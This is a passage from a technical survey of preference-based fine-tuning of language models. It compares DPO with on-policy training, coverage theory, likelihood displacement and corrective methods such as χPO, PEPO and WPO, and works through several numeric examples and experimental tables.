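These theorems concern learners trained to match a source, so they apply most directly to SFT on another model's responses. They don't cover DPO, which has no such source to match. Rohatgi and colleagues' limit on per-token losses doesn't cover DPO either, because its loss isn't a sum over tokens.

The closest link is Pan and colleagues' special case, in which the current policy writes the rejected responses and DPO becomes roughly SFT on the chosen ones. A small model trained this way on GPT-4's chosen responses could show the error growth that Rohatgi and colleagues describe. When other models wrote both responses, the theory neither establishes nor rules out errors that grow with length, so experiments are needed to answer the question.

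### Win rates by response length

Li and Khashabi compared win rates across response lengths to see whether length explained the advantage of on-policy data in math and coding. The advantage didn't grow with length, either on math and coding prompts or on creative writing and recommendation prompts. If outside data made a policy much worse at handling its own text, the advantage should have been larger in longer responses, so the result is some evidence against a large effect.

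The AlpacaEval evaluation is a weak test of compounding because answers to its instructions usually run to a few hundred tokens, and Li and Khashabi capped them at 2,048. They also used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable token, so it never had to recover from a bad token sampled by chance.

The groups were also small. If about 100 math and coding prompts fall into four equal length groups, each has 25, and a win rate near 27% has a standard error of about 9 points. Suppose a policy trained on outside data ruins its response with probability 0.001 at each token, and one trained on its own data does so with probability 0.0005. The gap in ruined responses would grow from 5 points at 100 tokens to 17 points at 500, an increase that could easily go undetected with groups of 25.

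Nobody assigned the response lengths, so comparing errors by length also means comparing different kinds of prompts. Prompts that call for long answers differ from those that call for short ones, and two policies may answer the same prompt at different lengths.

### Teachers that take over from the student

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes responses or acts in an environment, and a teacher model supplies its own probabilities for every token the student wrote. This method is closer to DAgger than DPO is, because the teacher gives feedback at each of the student's prefixes. Research has found that it can still fail in long tasks, and a common explanation is that the student's mistakes lead to states where the teacher is no longer reliable.

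Zhao and Yu (2026) tested this explanation in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*. They had an untrained student, Qwen3.5-4B, attempt household tasks, online shopping and simulated science experiments. They then looked for the turns, from the fifth onward, where the student's token probabilities differed most from those of the teacher, Qwen3.5-9B. The teacher took over at each of these turns eight times and continued to the end of the task.

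| Environment | Student finished (%) | Teacher finished after taking over (%) | Student's failures that a takeover rescued (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household) | 39.9 | 44.2 | 45.2 |
| WebShop (shopping) | 6.1 | 10.2 | 14.4 |
| ScienceWorld (experiments) | 18.6 | 27.5 | 51.7 |

Zhao and Yu call the compounding-error explanation incomplete because the teacher could still finish from many of these states. They attribute the problem to scoring one token at a time. Checking a cupboard once more looks reasonable on its own, so the teacher gives it a decent probability, but a student that learns to keep checking runs out of turns. When they put one of the teacher's successful completions into its context, the teacher's probabilities for the student's hedging and searching words fell about two to three times as much as those for the student's other words.

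They then fine-tuned the teacher to give these better-informed scores without seeing a completion. Students trained with the new scores beat the best of three competing methods by 12.8 points on average across twelve combinations of models and environments, with one training run each. The students were already learning from their own behavior, so the improvement came from better feedback.

The takeover results don't rule out harm from the student's earlier mistakes, though. The teacher gained only 4 to 9 points over the student, and the rescue rates are higher partly because the teacher had eight attempts. When the teacher acted alone from the start on held-out tasks, it finished 63.1% of the household tasks and 33.5% of the shopping tasks, far more than after taking over. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different and Zhao and Yu had picked difficult states with fewer turns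 left. Still, it suggests that the student's earlier actions had done damage, some of which the teacher could repair.

A judge who compares finished runs can see that one agent ran out of turns, which token-by-token scoring can miss. Preference labels on whole runs can therefore reflect this failure, but they don't show which turn was wasted.

### On-policy targets that favor a wrong start

Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, study a student with several teachers. Off-policy distillation trains the student on the teachers' own responses and aims for a weighted average of the teachers' distributions. On-policy distillation aims for a geometric mean, which multiplies the teachers' probabilities for each whole response, takes a root and rescales. Over long responses, this target can favor an incorrect prefix, so the problem would remain even if the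 student matched the target exactly.

Suppose an expert teacher starts correctly with probability 0.9 and a second teacher with probability 0.5. If the response ended there, the geometric mean would start correctly 75% of the time. Now suppose the teachers continue a correct start in slightly different words but continue a wrong start identically, so that the overlap between their next-token distributions, $\sum_a\sqrt{p_1(a)\,p_2(a)}$, is 0.98 after a correct start and 1 after a wrong one. With 50 more tokens, the share of correct starts falls to 52%. With 100 more, it falls to 28%, because the teachers' closer agreement on how to continue a wrong start now outweighs the expert's preference for a correct one.

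Di and colleagues point out that when training keeps the student close to its starting model, that model can act as a second teacher, so the problem can arise without a pool of teachers. Their analysis is about distillation, but a similar effect seems possible in DPO, whose ideal policy is also a product of distributions over whole responses.

Other work points in both directions. Li and colleagues (2026) found that a teacher's guidance became less useful after longer student-written prefixes, with instability starting at later tokens and spreading to earlier ones. This fits Zhao and Yu's finding that a teacher can act well from a state and still score it badly. On the other side, Sriraman and colleagues (2026) studied learning from an expert whose demonstrations contain errors. They found that the number of demonstrations an offline learner needs to match the error-free expert can grow exponentially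 with length, while an on-policy learner that knows how the errors arise needs far fewer. If 5% of actions are wrong, only 0.6% of 100-step demonstrations are free of errors, which suggests why length could matter so much.

### What a decisive test would vary

An experiment on preference data would have to set the response length in advance instead of sorting finished responses by length. Chains of arithmetic or logic steps would allow this, because the researcher can ask for 10, 40 or 200 steps of the same difficulty and check each one. At each length, the researcher would train separate copies of the same starting model on pairs from that model itself, another model of similar ability, or a much larger model. The sources would need equal numbers of pairs, similar response lengths, and the same rates of correct chosen and rejected responses, because otherwise quality could explain any difference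 in the results.

More failures in longer chains wouldn't be enough to show compounding, because even with a constant error rate of 2% per step, 18% of 10-step chains and 55% of 40-step chains contain an error. A researcher would have to compare the error rate before a policy's first mistake with the rate after it, and could also insert the same mistake into every policy's chain to see which ones recover. If preference data from other models causes compounding, policies trained on it should do worse mainly after a mistake. Repeating the experiment with smaller and larger starting models would test whether the effect is strongest in models that can't match the one that produced the data.

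## What happens to responses the training data do not cover

A policy trained with DPO can fail even without a chain of compounding mistakes. The DPO loss depends only on the responses in the dataset, so training can lower the loss while moving probability to responses the dataset doesn't contain.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the dataset holds one pair, with A chosen over B. With $\beta=0.1$, the losses are:

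| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.693 |
| A-heavy policy | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.589 |
| C-heavy policy | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.589 |

Both new policies make A nine times as likely as B, so they have the same loss. The C-heavy policy has a pairwise accuracy of 100%, even though it writes C nine times out of ten. The dataset contains no comparisons involving C, so C could be an excellent answer or nonsense.

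The RLHF objective would distinguish the two policies, because it penalizes each policy's KL divergence from the reference model, averaged over that policy's own responses. This divergence is 0.33 for the A-heavy policy and 1.79 for the C-heavy one.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for the case where each response appears in only one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for every response. A policy then reaches the lowest possible loss if it gives every rejected response a probability of zero and every chosen response any probability above zero. It can therefore reach this loss while putting nearly all its probability on responses outside the dataset. A larger $\beta$ can slow the approach to such a policy but doesn't rule it out.

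Assuming that every response has its own parameters is extreme, though models do have far more parameters than a dataset has labels. If several judges compared A and B and disagreed, their labels would limit the gap between the two probabilities. If 80% of judges preferred A, the loss would be lowest when A was 4 times as likely as B with $\beta=1$, or about a million times as likely with $\beta=0.1$. C could still have any probability.

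The theorem only identifies which policies have the lowest loss, and some of those policies are good. The policy a training run reaches depends on the gradient.

### Likelihood displacement

For each pair, the gradient of the DPO loss pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down with equal weight. If a policy kept one adjustable score per response and turned the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them, training on A over B would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. After A's and B's scores had each changed by 1, the probabilities would be 0.82, 0.11 and 0.07, so C would lose probability. This kind of training never leads to the C-heavy policy. C gains at first only if the rejected response starts out more likely than the chosen one, because lowering B then frees more probability than A takes up.

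A language model uses the same parameters for all responses, so training that changes the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others. Fisch and colleagues analyze a very simple case, a model that ignores word order and has one score per word. Suppose its vocabulary is "It", "is", "Canberra" and "Sydney", all equally likely at first, and it is trained to prefer "It is Canberra" over "It is Sydney". Only the scores of the two city names change, because the other words appear in both responses. Before training, "It is Canberra" and "Canberra Canberra Canberra", which is not in the training data, each have a probability of 1.6%. Once the score of "Canberra" has risen by 3 and that of "Sydney" has fallen by 3, the probability of "It is Canberra" is 0.2% and that of "Canberra Canberra Canberra" is 75%.

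The chosen response has become less likely, which is called likelihood displacement. The probability has gone to a response that exaggerates how the chosen one differed from the rejected one. Real models do use word order, so they should be less prone to this. But Geng and colleagues saw a similar result when they trained a model to prefer three headings to two, and it turned nearly every word into a heading.

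Very unlikely rejected responses make displacement worse. A log-probability can't rise above 0 but can fall without limit, so a policy can always reduce the loss by making the rejected response even less likely. Unlikely tokens also get larger updates, because the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. A token at 0.99 in the chosen response therefore gets an upward push of only 0.01, while a token at 0.001 in the rejected response gets a downward push of 0.999. If the chosen response is likely under the model and the rejected one is not, most of the update goes toward suppressing text that the model would hardly ever write. These large updates also affect the chosen response, which often shares words and patterns with the rejected one.

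Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, describe the imbalance through gradients with respect to the two probabilities, $\pi_w$ for the chosen response and $\pi_l$ for the rejected one:

$$\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial\pi_l}\right|\Big/\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial\pi_w}\right|=\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_l}$$

If the chosen response has probability 0.10 and the rejected response 0.001, the gradient with respect to probability is 100 times as large for the rejected response. This ratio overstates the imbalance, because training adjusts the model's parameters rather than the probabilities directly. A small probability changes less when the parameters change, which cancels the factor of 100 and leaves the milder imbalance in $1-p$.

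Yan and colleagues first tested their account on a tiny network with four prompts and ten responses, two of which never appeared in a training pair. The chosen responses became more likely at first and then less likely, while the two unseen responses gained probability. The effect was mildest when the chosen and rejected responses both started at a probability of 0.12, a stand-in for on-policy data, and stronger when they started at 0.02. But the network trained for up to 2,000 passes over the data, whereas DPO on a language model typically uses one or a few.

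They then trained Baichuan2 models on mathematics with the four combinations of on-policy and off-policy responses. The table gives the percentage of answers that received full marks from GPT-4, averaged over two test sets.

| Chosen / rejected response from | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| Own model / own model | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Outside / own model | 32.9 | 44.2 |
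| Own model / outside | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Outside / outside | 26.8 | 46.6 |

The 13B results fit the account well, since the model got worse exactly when the rejected responses came from outside. The 33B results don't fit it well, as fully outside data gave the second-best result. The sources also differed in more than familiarity, because the outside chosen responses were the dataset's own solutions and the outside rejected ones came from Qwen1.5-7B, an older and weaker model.

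### Measuring coverage

Theorists measure how well a dataset covers a policy with a coverage coefficient, also known as a concentrability coefficient. If $\mu$ is the source of the data, the coefficient of a policy $\pi$ for one prompt is

$$C^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right]=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y\mid x)^2}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

and an average over prompts gives the overall value. It equals 1 when the policy matches the source, and it becomes large when the policy often writes responses that the source seldom writes. If the reference model is the source in the example, the coefficient is 1.6 for the A-heavy policy and 8.1 for the C-heavy one. If the source wrote C only once in 1,000 responses, the C-heavy policy's coefficient would be about 810. In typical guarantees, the number of pairs needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the coefficient.

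Small differences between the source's and the policy's token probabilities multiply over a response. Suppose the source picks between two words with equal probability at every step, while the policy picks them 61% and 39% of the time. The coefficient for one step is about 1.05. Over 200 tokens it is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000, and over 400 tokens about 300 million. Response length can therefore matter a great deal even if no mistake leads to another.

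These figures treat each response as unrelated to the others. That is too pessimistic for a model that learns features many responses share, since a comparison between two polite refusals can affect thousands of others. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* uses a coefficient based on such features, and this coefficient can be much smaller than the ratio of probabilities.

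### Covering one good policy or all of them

Some guarantees depend on the coefficient of a single good policy, and others on the largest coefficient of any policy the model could represent. Suppose the source writes A and B about equally often and C once in a million responses. A policy that always writes A has a coefficient of about 2, while one that always writes C has a coefficient of a million. A single-policy guarantee only requires the data to cover a policy worth learning, but an all-policy guarantee requires them to cover C as well, even if C is worthless. A language model can always produce gibberish that no source would write, so its all-policy coefficient is extremely large.

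The known guarantees for DPO require all-policy coverage because estimates for rarely compared responses are unreliable. Some are too high by chance, and a method that doesn't discount unreliable estimates will shift toward those responses. In *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), Song, Swamy and colleagues argue that DPO can fail without this broad coverage. In their counterexample, the reward function is close to the true one but corresponds to a policy far from the reference model. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee object that it is unclear whether DPO could produce such a policy, an objection that also applies to the C-heavy policy.

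The usual remedy is pessimism, which means discounting responses whose reward is uncertain. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, do this with chi-squared preference optimization, or χPO. It mainly changes one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of each probability ratio $z$ with

$$\phi(z)=z+\log z$$

The extra $z$ penalizes large increases in probability much more heavily. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and $\beta=0.1$, DPO's ideal policy can make a response up to about 22,000 times as likely as the reference model does, while χPO's can make it only about 11 times as likely. Huang and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee for χPO. They also construct a problem in which DPO's error shrinks only as $1/\log n$ with $n$ pairs, even with the best choice of $\beta$, while χPO's shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

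Their experiment on summarization shows where this helps in practice. The table gives win rates in percent.

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

With the usual $\beta=0.05$ and one pass, the difference is within the noise. χPO mainly protects against the effects of training for too long or with too small a $\beta$.

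Sampling from the policy addresses coverage more directly, because it changes the data. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* compares how many preference pairs offline and on-policy training need. Let $C$ be the initial coverage coefficient, $\varepsilon$ the error allowed in the policy's parameters, and $R$ the maximum distance between the starting and ideal parameters. Ignoring constants and minor factors, offline training needs at least $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs in the worst case, while on-policy DPO needs the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\log(R/\varepsilon)$. With $C=17{,}000$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $R=5$, these formulas give 1.7 million pairs for offline training and about 67,000 for on-policy DPO.

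The saving comes from the later rounds, when policies with better coverage generate the data. The first batch must still contain roughly $C$ pairs because the starting model generates it. The proof assumes that the judge's labels follow the true preferences and that the policies belong to a simple class whose scores are linear in fixed features. Tang and colleagues tested the coverage explanation on language models by giving online and offline training the same coverage.

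The same theory can favor another model's responses over a model's own. When another model wrote the offline data, the bound uses that model's coverage coefficient instead of the starting checkpoint's, and a strong outside model may cover the ideal policy better than a weak checkpoint does. The paper also describes a sampler that draws half its responses from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution designed to cover all the features. In theory, this sampler needs only two rounds, and its requirements no longer depend on the initial coverage. Li and Khashabi found that an equal mixture worked best, but their outside half came from ordinary datasets, so this theory explains their result at most partially.

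### Data from an unknown source

χPO's guarantee assumes that the reference model wrote the pairs. The method uses the reference model's probabilities to decide which responses have enough evidence behind them. For UltraFeedback this is wrong, since 17 other models wrote the responses, and nobody outside the companies concerned can compute GPT-4's probabilities for them.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem with three possible actions, of which the second is the best. The last two columns give the coverage coefficient of a policy that always takes the listed action, calculated from the true source and from the reference model.

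| Action | Mean reward | Share of the data | Reference probability | True coefficient | Coefficient from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 4% | 0.025% | 25 | 4,000 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 93% | 0.025% | 1.1 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 3% | 99.95% | 33 | 1.0 |

The data contain plenty of evidence about action 2 and little about action 3, but the reference model's probabilities suggest the reverse. χPO therefore discounts the high estimate for action 2 and picks a worse action. DPO fails because actions 1 and 3 are rare in the data, so it can overestimate one of them and choose it. When Barla and colleagues set the reference model equal to the source, χPO worked and beat DPO.

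Their own method, PEPO, estimates uncertainty from disagreement between models. It splits the dataset into separate parts and trains a small set of add-on weights on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. To generate text, it gives each response roughly the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to it, then rescales. The models tend to agree where data are plentiful, so the response keeps its probability. When data are scarce, the models differ by chance, and a response given 0.90 by one model and 0.05 by another counts as about 0.05 before rescaling. PEPO can be used without knowing who wrote the data, and it picked action 2 once the dataset was large enough.

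Barla and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee for PEPO, but only for a finite list of prompts and responses with a separate parameter for each combination. The number of pairs it requires grows with the square of the number of possible responses, so the guarantee has no practical value for text. They leave general policy classes open.

In experiments on UltraFeedback, a Llama model trained with PEPO beat its starting version 76.1% of the time, against 70.7% for χPO and 69.7% for DPO with an added SFT loss, with each method measured at its best epoch. For Mistral-7B the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. Ordinary DPO improved for a few epochs and then declined. However, only the three-action experiment varied whether the data's source was known, so combining several models might help a language model just as much when it wrote the data itself. PEPO also produces no single trained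 model, so developers can't easily use it before another stage of training.

### A wrong answer with full coverage

DPO can go wrong even when the dataset covers every response, if the policy can't represent the true preferences. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO then finds the closest fit it can, weighting each pair by how often it appears. So the choice of pairs affects the result even with unlimited data and clean labels.

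Their example has three responses with rewards of 3 (best), 2 (middle) and 1 (worst). The policy starts out uniform and has one adjustable parameter, $\theta$. The scores are $-\theta$ for the best response, $\theta$ for the middle one and 0 for the worst, so the policy can't favor the best and the middle response together over the worst. With $\beta=1$, DPO gives these results:

| Pairs in the data | Best | Middle | Worst | Average reward |
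|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| Only middle against worst | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| Only middle against best | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 2.20 |

In the second row, DPO correctly learns that the middle response is better than the worst. But it can do this only by raising $\theta$, which makes the best response much less likely. Adding a few comparisons with the best response wouldn't help much if the other pairs greatly outnumbered them.

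The models that write a dataset's responses determine which comparisons are common in it, so the choice of models can matter here even when every response gets some coverage. A pool of mediocre and weak models, for instance, supplies mostly comparisons like those in the second row. A policy with one parameter is an extreme case, and a model with billions of parameters can fit preferences far better. Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds variables to the loss so that the policy no longer has to fit preferences it can't represent.

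### What the corrections fix

Without new labels, a correction cannot show whether C is a good response. It can only limit the probability the model assigns to C, or reduce the side effects of training on unfamiliar text.

WPO, the 2024 method by Zhou and colleagues, gives more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. In principle the weight should be the product of the two responses' probabilities, but these are tiny and vary enormously, so WPO uses the average probability per token, adjusted for the model's confidence at each step. This compromise greatly shrinks the differences between responses. A response that averages 0.8 per token gets a similar weight to one that averages 0.7, although over 200 tokens it is about 400 billion times as likely.

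WPO reduces the influence of very unlikely rejected responses, which make displacement worse. On UltraFeedback it raised the length-controlled win rate from 20.6% with DPO to 24.4% for Mistral-7B, and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over five runs. When most of the responses came from the model being trained, the gain shrank to 1.6 points for Llama-3, as expected if WPO works by closing the gap between the data and the policy, but rose slightly to 4.1 points for Mistral. WPO can't improve coverage, because when the data contain only A over B, any positive weight leaves the A-heavy and C-heavy policies equally good.

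Rafailov and colleagues suggested supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses before DPO, which makes the data more probable under the model being trained. In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026) tested a variant with responses that a teacher model had generated during its own reinforcement learning. They first fine-tuned smaller student models on correct answers to the easiest problems, then ran DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers to harder ones.

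Gemma-2-2B, which assigned very low probability to the teacher's responses, scored 4.3% on the MATH500 benchmark with DPO alone and 17.1% with the warm-up. The warm-up changed scores by at most three points in either direction for the three students that already assigned the responses fairly high probability. These results suggest that unfamiliar data is a serious problem mainly in extreme cases, though Tiwari and colleagues ran each configuration only once. For Gemma, fine-tuning alone on the teacher responses to which it assigned the highest probability scored 4.7 points higher than the two-stage recipe, so DPO may not have been worth using there.

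Warm-up changes the starting point but not the DPO loss, so probability can still move to C later. Other corrections change the objective itself. Some developers keep an SFT loss on the chosen response throughout DPO. Fisch and colleagues' pessimistic version of DPO adds a penalty for drift that averages over the reference model's responses, including ones absent from the pairs. These are the values for the two policies in the opening example, where lower is better:

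| Quantity | A-heavy policy | C-heavy policy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO loss | 0.589 | 0.589 |
| χPO loss | 0.521 | 0.581 |
| SFT loss on A | 0.21 | 2.41 |
| Drift measured on the reference model's responses | 0.46 | 2.22 |

All three additions favor the A-heavy policy, so they address the flaw in the example. But they discourage moving to C whether or not C is good, and the drift penalty relies on a reference model that may be poor. Huang and colleagues also prove that, in general, adding an SFT loss isn't enough for a single-policy guarantee.

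Fisch and colleagues tested their objectives on summaries after biasing the preference data for or against longer ones. Their methods did better than DPO when the data had this bias and about equally well when it didn't. This suggests that the methods are robust to misleading preferences, but it doesn't show whether they help with responses from other models. Yan and colleagues instead slow the fall in the rejected response's probability by giving it a smaller $\beta$ than the chosen one. This beat ordinary DPO on their mathematics tests, but too small a value made the results worse on a poetry test.

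*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) adds a third response to each pair, which the reference model generates by always picking its most probable token. Training lowers this response's probability, but only while the policy assigns a higher probability to the rejected response than to the chosen one. The length-controlled win rate rose from 41.8% with DPO to 46.4% with this method for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 66.9% to 78.2% for Gemma-2-9B.

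The penalty doesn't fix poor coverage. In the example it would be inactive for both policies, because both already rank A above B. When active, it lowers the probability of one more response without controlling where that probability goes. The reference model's usual answer may also be good. Sun chose the settings on AlpacaEval, the same benchmark used to measure the reported gains, and didn't compare on-policy with off-policy data, so the higher win rates may have little to do with which model wrote the responses.

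## What controlled comparisons show about the cause of the gap

Online preference training often beats offline training, but the two differ in several ways. In online training, the policy learns from its own responses, it generates new ones as it changes, and a separate model usually labels them. Offline training could do worse because its data lacks the prefixes the policy produces, covers too narrow a range of responses, contains weak responses, or has poor labels. A few studies have varied one of these factors while holding most of the others fixed.

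### One loss and two sources of responses

Tang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran the founding study in 2024 on small T5 language models. They used four public sets of human comparisons, covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat from Chatbot Arena. The experiment had four steps:

1. They trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters on the human comparisons and treated its judgments as the truth.
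2. The golden model relabeled every pair.
3. For offline training, a policy with 770 million parameters learned directly from the relabeled pairs.
4. For online training, a proxy preference model of the same size first learned from those pairs. The policy then wrote two new responses to each prompt throughout training, and the proxy labeled them.

Both versions used the loss of identity preference optimization (IPO), a close relative of DPO:

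$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(y_w)-\Delta_\theta(y_l)]-\tfrac12\big)^2\Big]$$

The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' log-ratios widens, whereas the IPO loss is lowest at a gap of $1/(2\beta)$. With $\beta=0.1$, that gap is 5, which means the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's is about 148 times what it was under the reference model.

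A policy that moves further from its starting point can improve more, but it can also exploit errors in its labels more. Tang and colleagues therefore compared policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. They measured each policy's win rate against a fixed, strong policy on 2,048 prompts, with the golden model as judge. Win rates rose at first as KL divergence increased, then fell. Online training generally did better than offline training at equal KL divergence, and its best win rate was higher on all four tasks, most clearly on summarization and helpfulness.

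Two features of the comparison favored offline training. The offline labels came directly from the golden judge, while the online labels came from a smaller model trained to imitate that judge. Tang and colleagues also tried several learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths for the offline runs, but only one configuration for the online runs. Online training's lead therefore can't be due to better labels or more tuning.

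However, the SFT stage had trained the policy on both responses from every pair, so it already wrote text much like the offline responses. The gap probably comes mostly from the policy's drift during training, and it is weak evidence of how much harm a different model's responses would do.

### The same data in a different order

Online training might do better only because its data covers more of the responses that matter. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every labeled pair from the online run in the order the policy generated them. The run had 4,000 steps of 32 pairs each, for a total of 128,000 pairs. Training a fresh copy of the starting policy on these pairs in the same order reproduces the online run, apart from small numerical differences between computers.

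They then shuffled the file. The responses, labels and number of pairs stayed the same, but most of online training's advantage over the original offline pairs disappeared. Better coverage, which *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* gives as the reason for on-policy training's advantage, therefore can't be the whole explanation here. On Chatbot Arena, though, shuffled data came much closer to online training.

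Light shuffling did not hurt performance, which dropped only when the order was badly disturbed. This suggests that the data need to match the current policy only roughly, which helps developers who collect fresh responses in batches. With a fully shuffled file, the policy trains on some responses from a much later policy near the start and on some that it no longer produces near the end.

This result counts against the compounding-error explanation. The shuffled file contains the mistakes that a policy made at every stage of online training, along with the prefixes those mistakes produced. DAgger pools its data in much the same way. If missing prefixes were the main cause, training on the shuffled file should have closed most of the gap. The file might still lack some mistakes that the new policy makes, because shuffling changes how that policy develops during training.

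The result was different when Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a "Best-of-2" loss, which is SFT on the better response of each pair and does not penalize the worse one. Training on the shuffled data now closely matched online training. Online training still beat training on the original offline data on two of the three tasks, but on Chatbot Arena the two did about equally well.

Having the right responses was enough when the loss only imitated them, as DAgger's success would suggest, but their timing also mattered when the loss lowered the probability of some responses. This is plausibly because lowering the probability of responses that the policy rarely writes has side effects. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't isolate it, and the Best-of-2 policies could be compared only over the range of KL divergence that their loss reached.

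### Better responses from a later policy

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the offline data were simply too poor. They took the online policy after 800 and after 4,000 steps, had these versions write new responses, and had the golden model label the pairs. The starting policy then trained offline on each set:

| Who wrote the two responses | Result of offline training |
|---|---|
| The original pairs, close to the SFT model | Hard to beat |
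| SFT model and 800-step policy | About as good, depending on the task |
| 800-step and 4,000-step policies | Worse |
| 4,000-step policy, both responses | Slightly better than no preference training |

The trained policies get worse down the table even though the responses get better, so high-quality responses alone weren't enough. Two samples from the 4,000-step policy may differ too little to provide much training signal, but pairing 800-step with 4,000-step responses widened the difference and didn't fix the problem. Having at least one response from the SFT model did help.

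This part of the study is the most relevant to authorship because the starting policy learns from text that a different policy wrote. In theory, IPO should at least improve on the policy that generated the data, but the trained policies fell far short of it. Tang and colleagues suspect the theory fails because it assumes the data cover every possible response.

The result agrees with Geng and colleagues' finding that pairs from two very strong models made a student worse. It is harder to reconcile with Pan and colleagues' large gains from improving the chosen responses. Their policy had 8 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the policy here, and their best pairs combined a strong response with a much weaker one.

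Tang and colleagues also tested larger policies, with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, using the same proxy. On two of three tasks, the gap between shuffled and online data shrank considerably as the policy grew. The gap between the original offline data and online data also shrank, but more slowly. Coverage may therefore explain more of the difference for larger models, and timing less. It is unclear how far this trend continues, because the larger policies were trained with smaller batches for fewer steps, and even the largest is small by current standards.

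All of these experiments also capped responses at 128 tokens, which leaves little room for errors to compound. They can therefore show that something else causes a gap, but not that compounding is harmless in long responses.

### When fresh samples help

Tajwar and colleagues studied the timing of data in another way in 2024. In their experiments, a model writes a batch of responses, a reward model scores them, and the model trains on 64 of them at a time. With a batch of 64, every update uses fresh responses. With a batch of 256, the last update uses responses from a policy three updates old. The reward model and the size of each update stay the same, so only the age of the responses varies.

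They tested this on artificial tasks in which the correct reward depended only on length. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, gave these results:

| Task | Best responses under the starting model | Effect of fresher samples |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest response wins | Unlikely | Faster and better learning |
| Response closest to the average of 203 wins | Likely | Almost none |
| Shortest wins, and 95% of the preference data are cut short | Unlikely | Larger gains in the reward model's score |

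An online version of DPO also beat offline DPO on the first and third tasks but not the second. With real preference data and a 1.4-billion-parameter model, fresher samples again gave higher reward.

Compounding error probably doesn't explain these gains. On the first task the ideal response is empty, so responses get shorter as the policy improves, which leaves less room for mistakes to accumulate. Tajwar and colleagues found the same pattern in a toy problem with ten-token responses, where the reward is the average of separate scores for each token, so a wrong token doesn't reduce the reward available from later ones. Fresh samples seem to help because the policy has to move a long way, and each batch provides information about which responses close to its current ones are better.

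This pattern can be reconciled with Sun and colleagues' result, in which weaker models needed outside responses first. A model can learn to shorten its responses gradually because some of its samples are always shorter than others, but a weak model may never write an answer good enough to learn from. Also, most of the off-policy data in Tajwar and colleagues' tests came from older versions of the same model, so their results are more about the effect of a model changing after its data was sampled than about the effect of using another model's responses.

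### Judging can be easier than writing

Online training can beat offline DPO even when its reward model was trained only on the old preference pairs. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy and colleagues attribute this to a generation-verification gap, meaning that judging a response is often easier to learn than writing one.

In a maze, for example, a model that judges routes only has to learn that a route reaching the goal without crossing a wall beats any route that doesn't, while a model that produces routes has to know which way to turn at every point. A limited number of comparisons might be enough to learn to judge routes but not to produce them. Online training then turns the simple judge into a policy, so in effect it searches only among policies that are best according to some simple judge, whereas offline DPO has to search among all policies.

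Swamy and colleagues tested this on summarization with Pythia models. They trained a reward model and a DPO policy from the same SFT checkpoint on the same human comparisons. For the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries per prompt, and ordinary DPO then trained on the two that the reward model scored highest and lowest. GPT-4o rated the online version clearly better after the same number of gradient steps. When they varied the amount of preference data, the lead stayed at 10 to 12 points.

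Other results support the idea that judging summaries is comparatively simple. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of many summaries about as well as reward models of the policy's size. A separate reward model also ranked unseen pairs more accurately than the DPO policy did. Nearly tripling the online data by adding prompts barely improved the result, so the benefit didn't come from having more samples.

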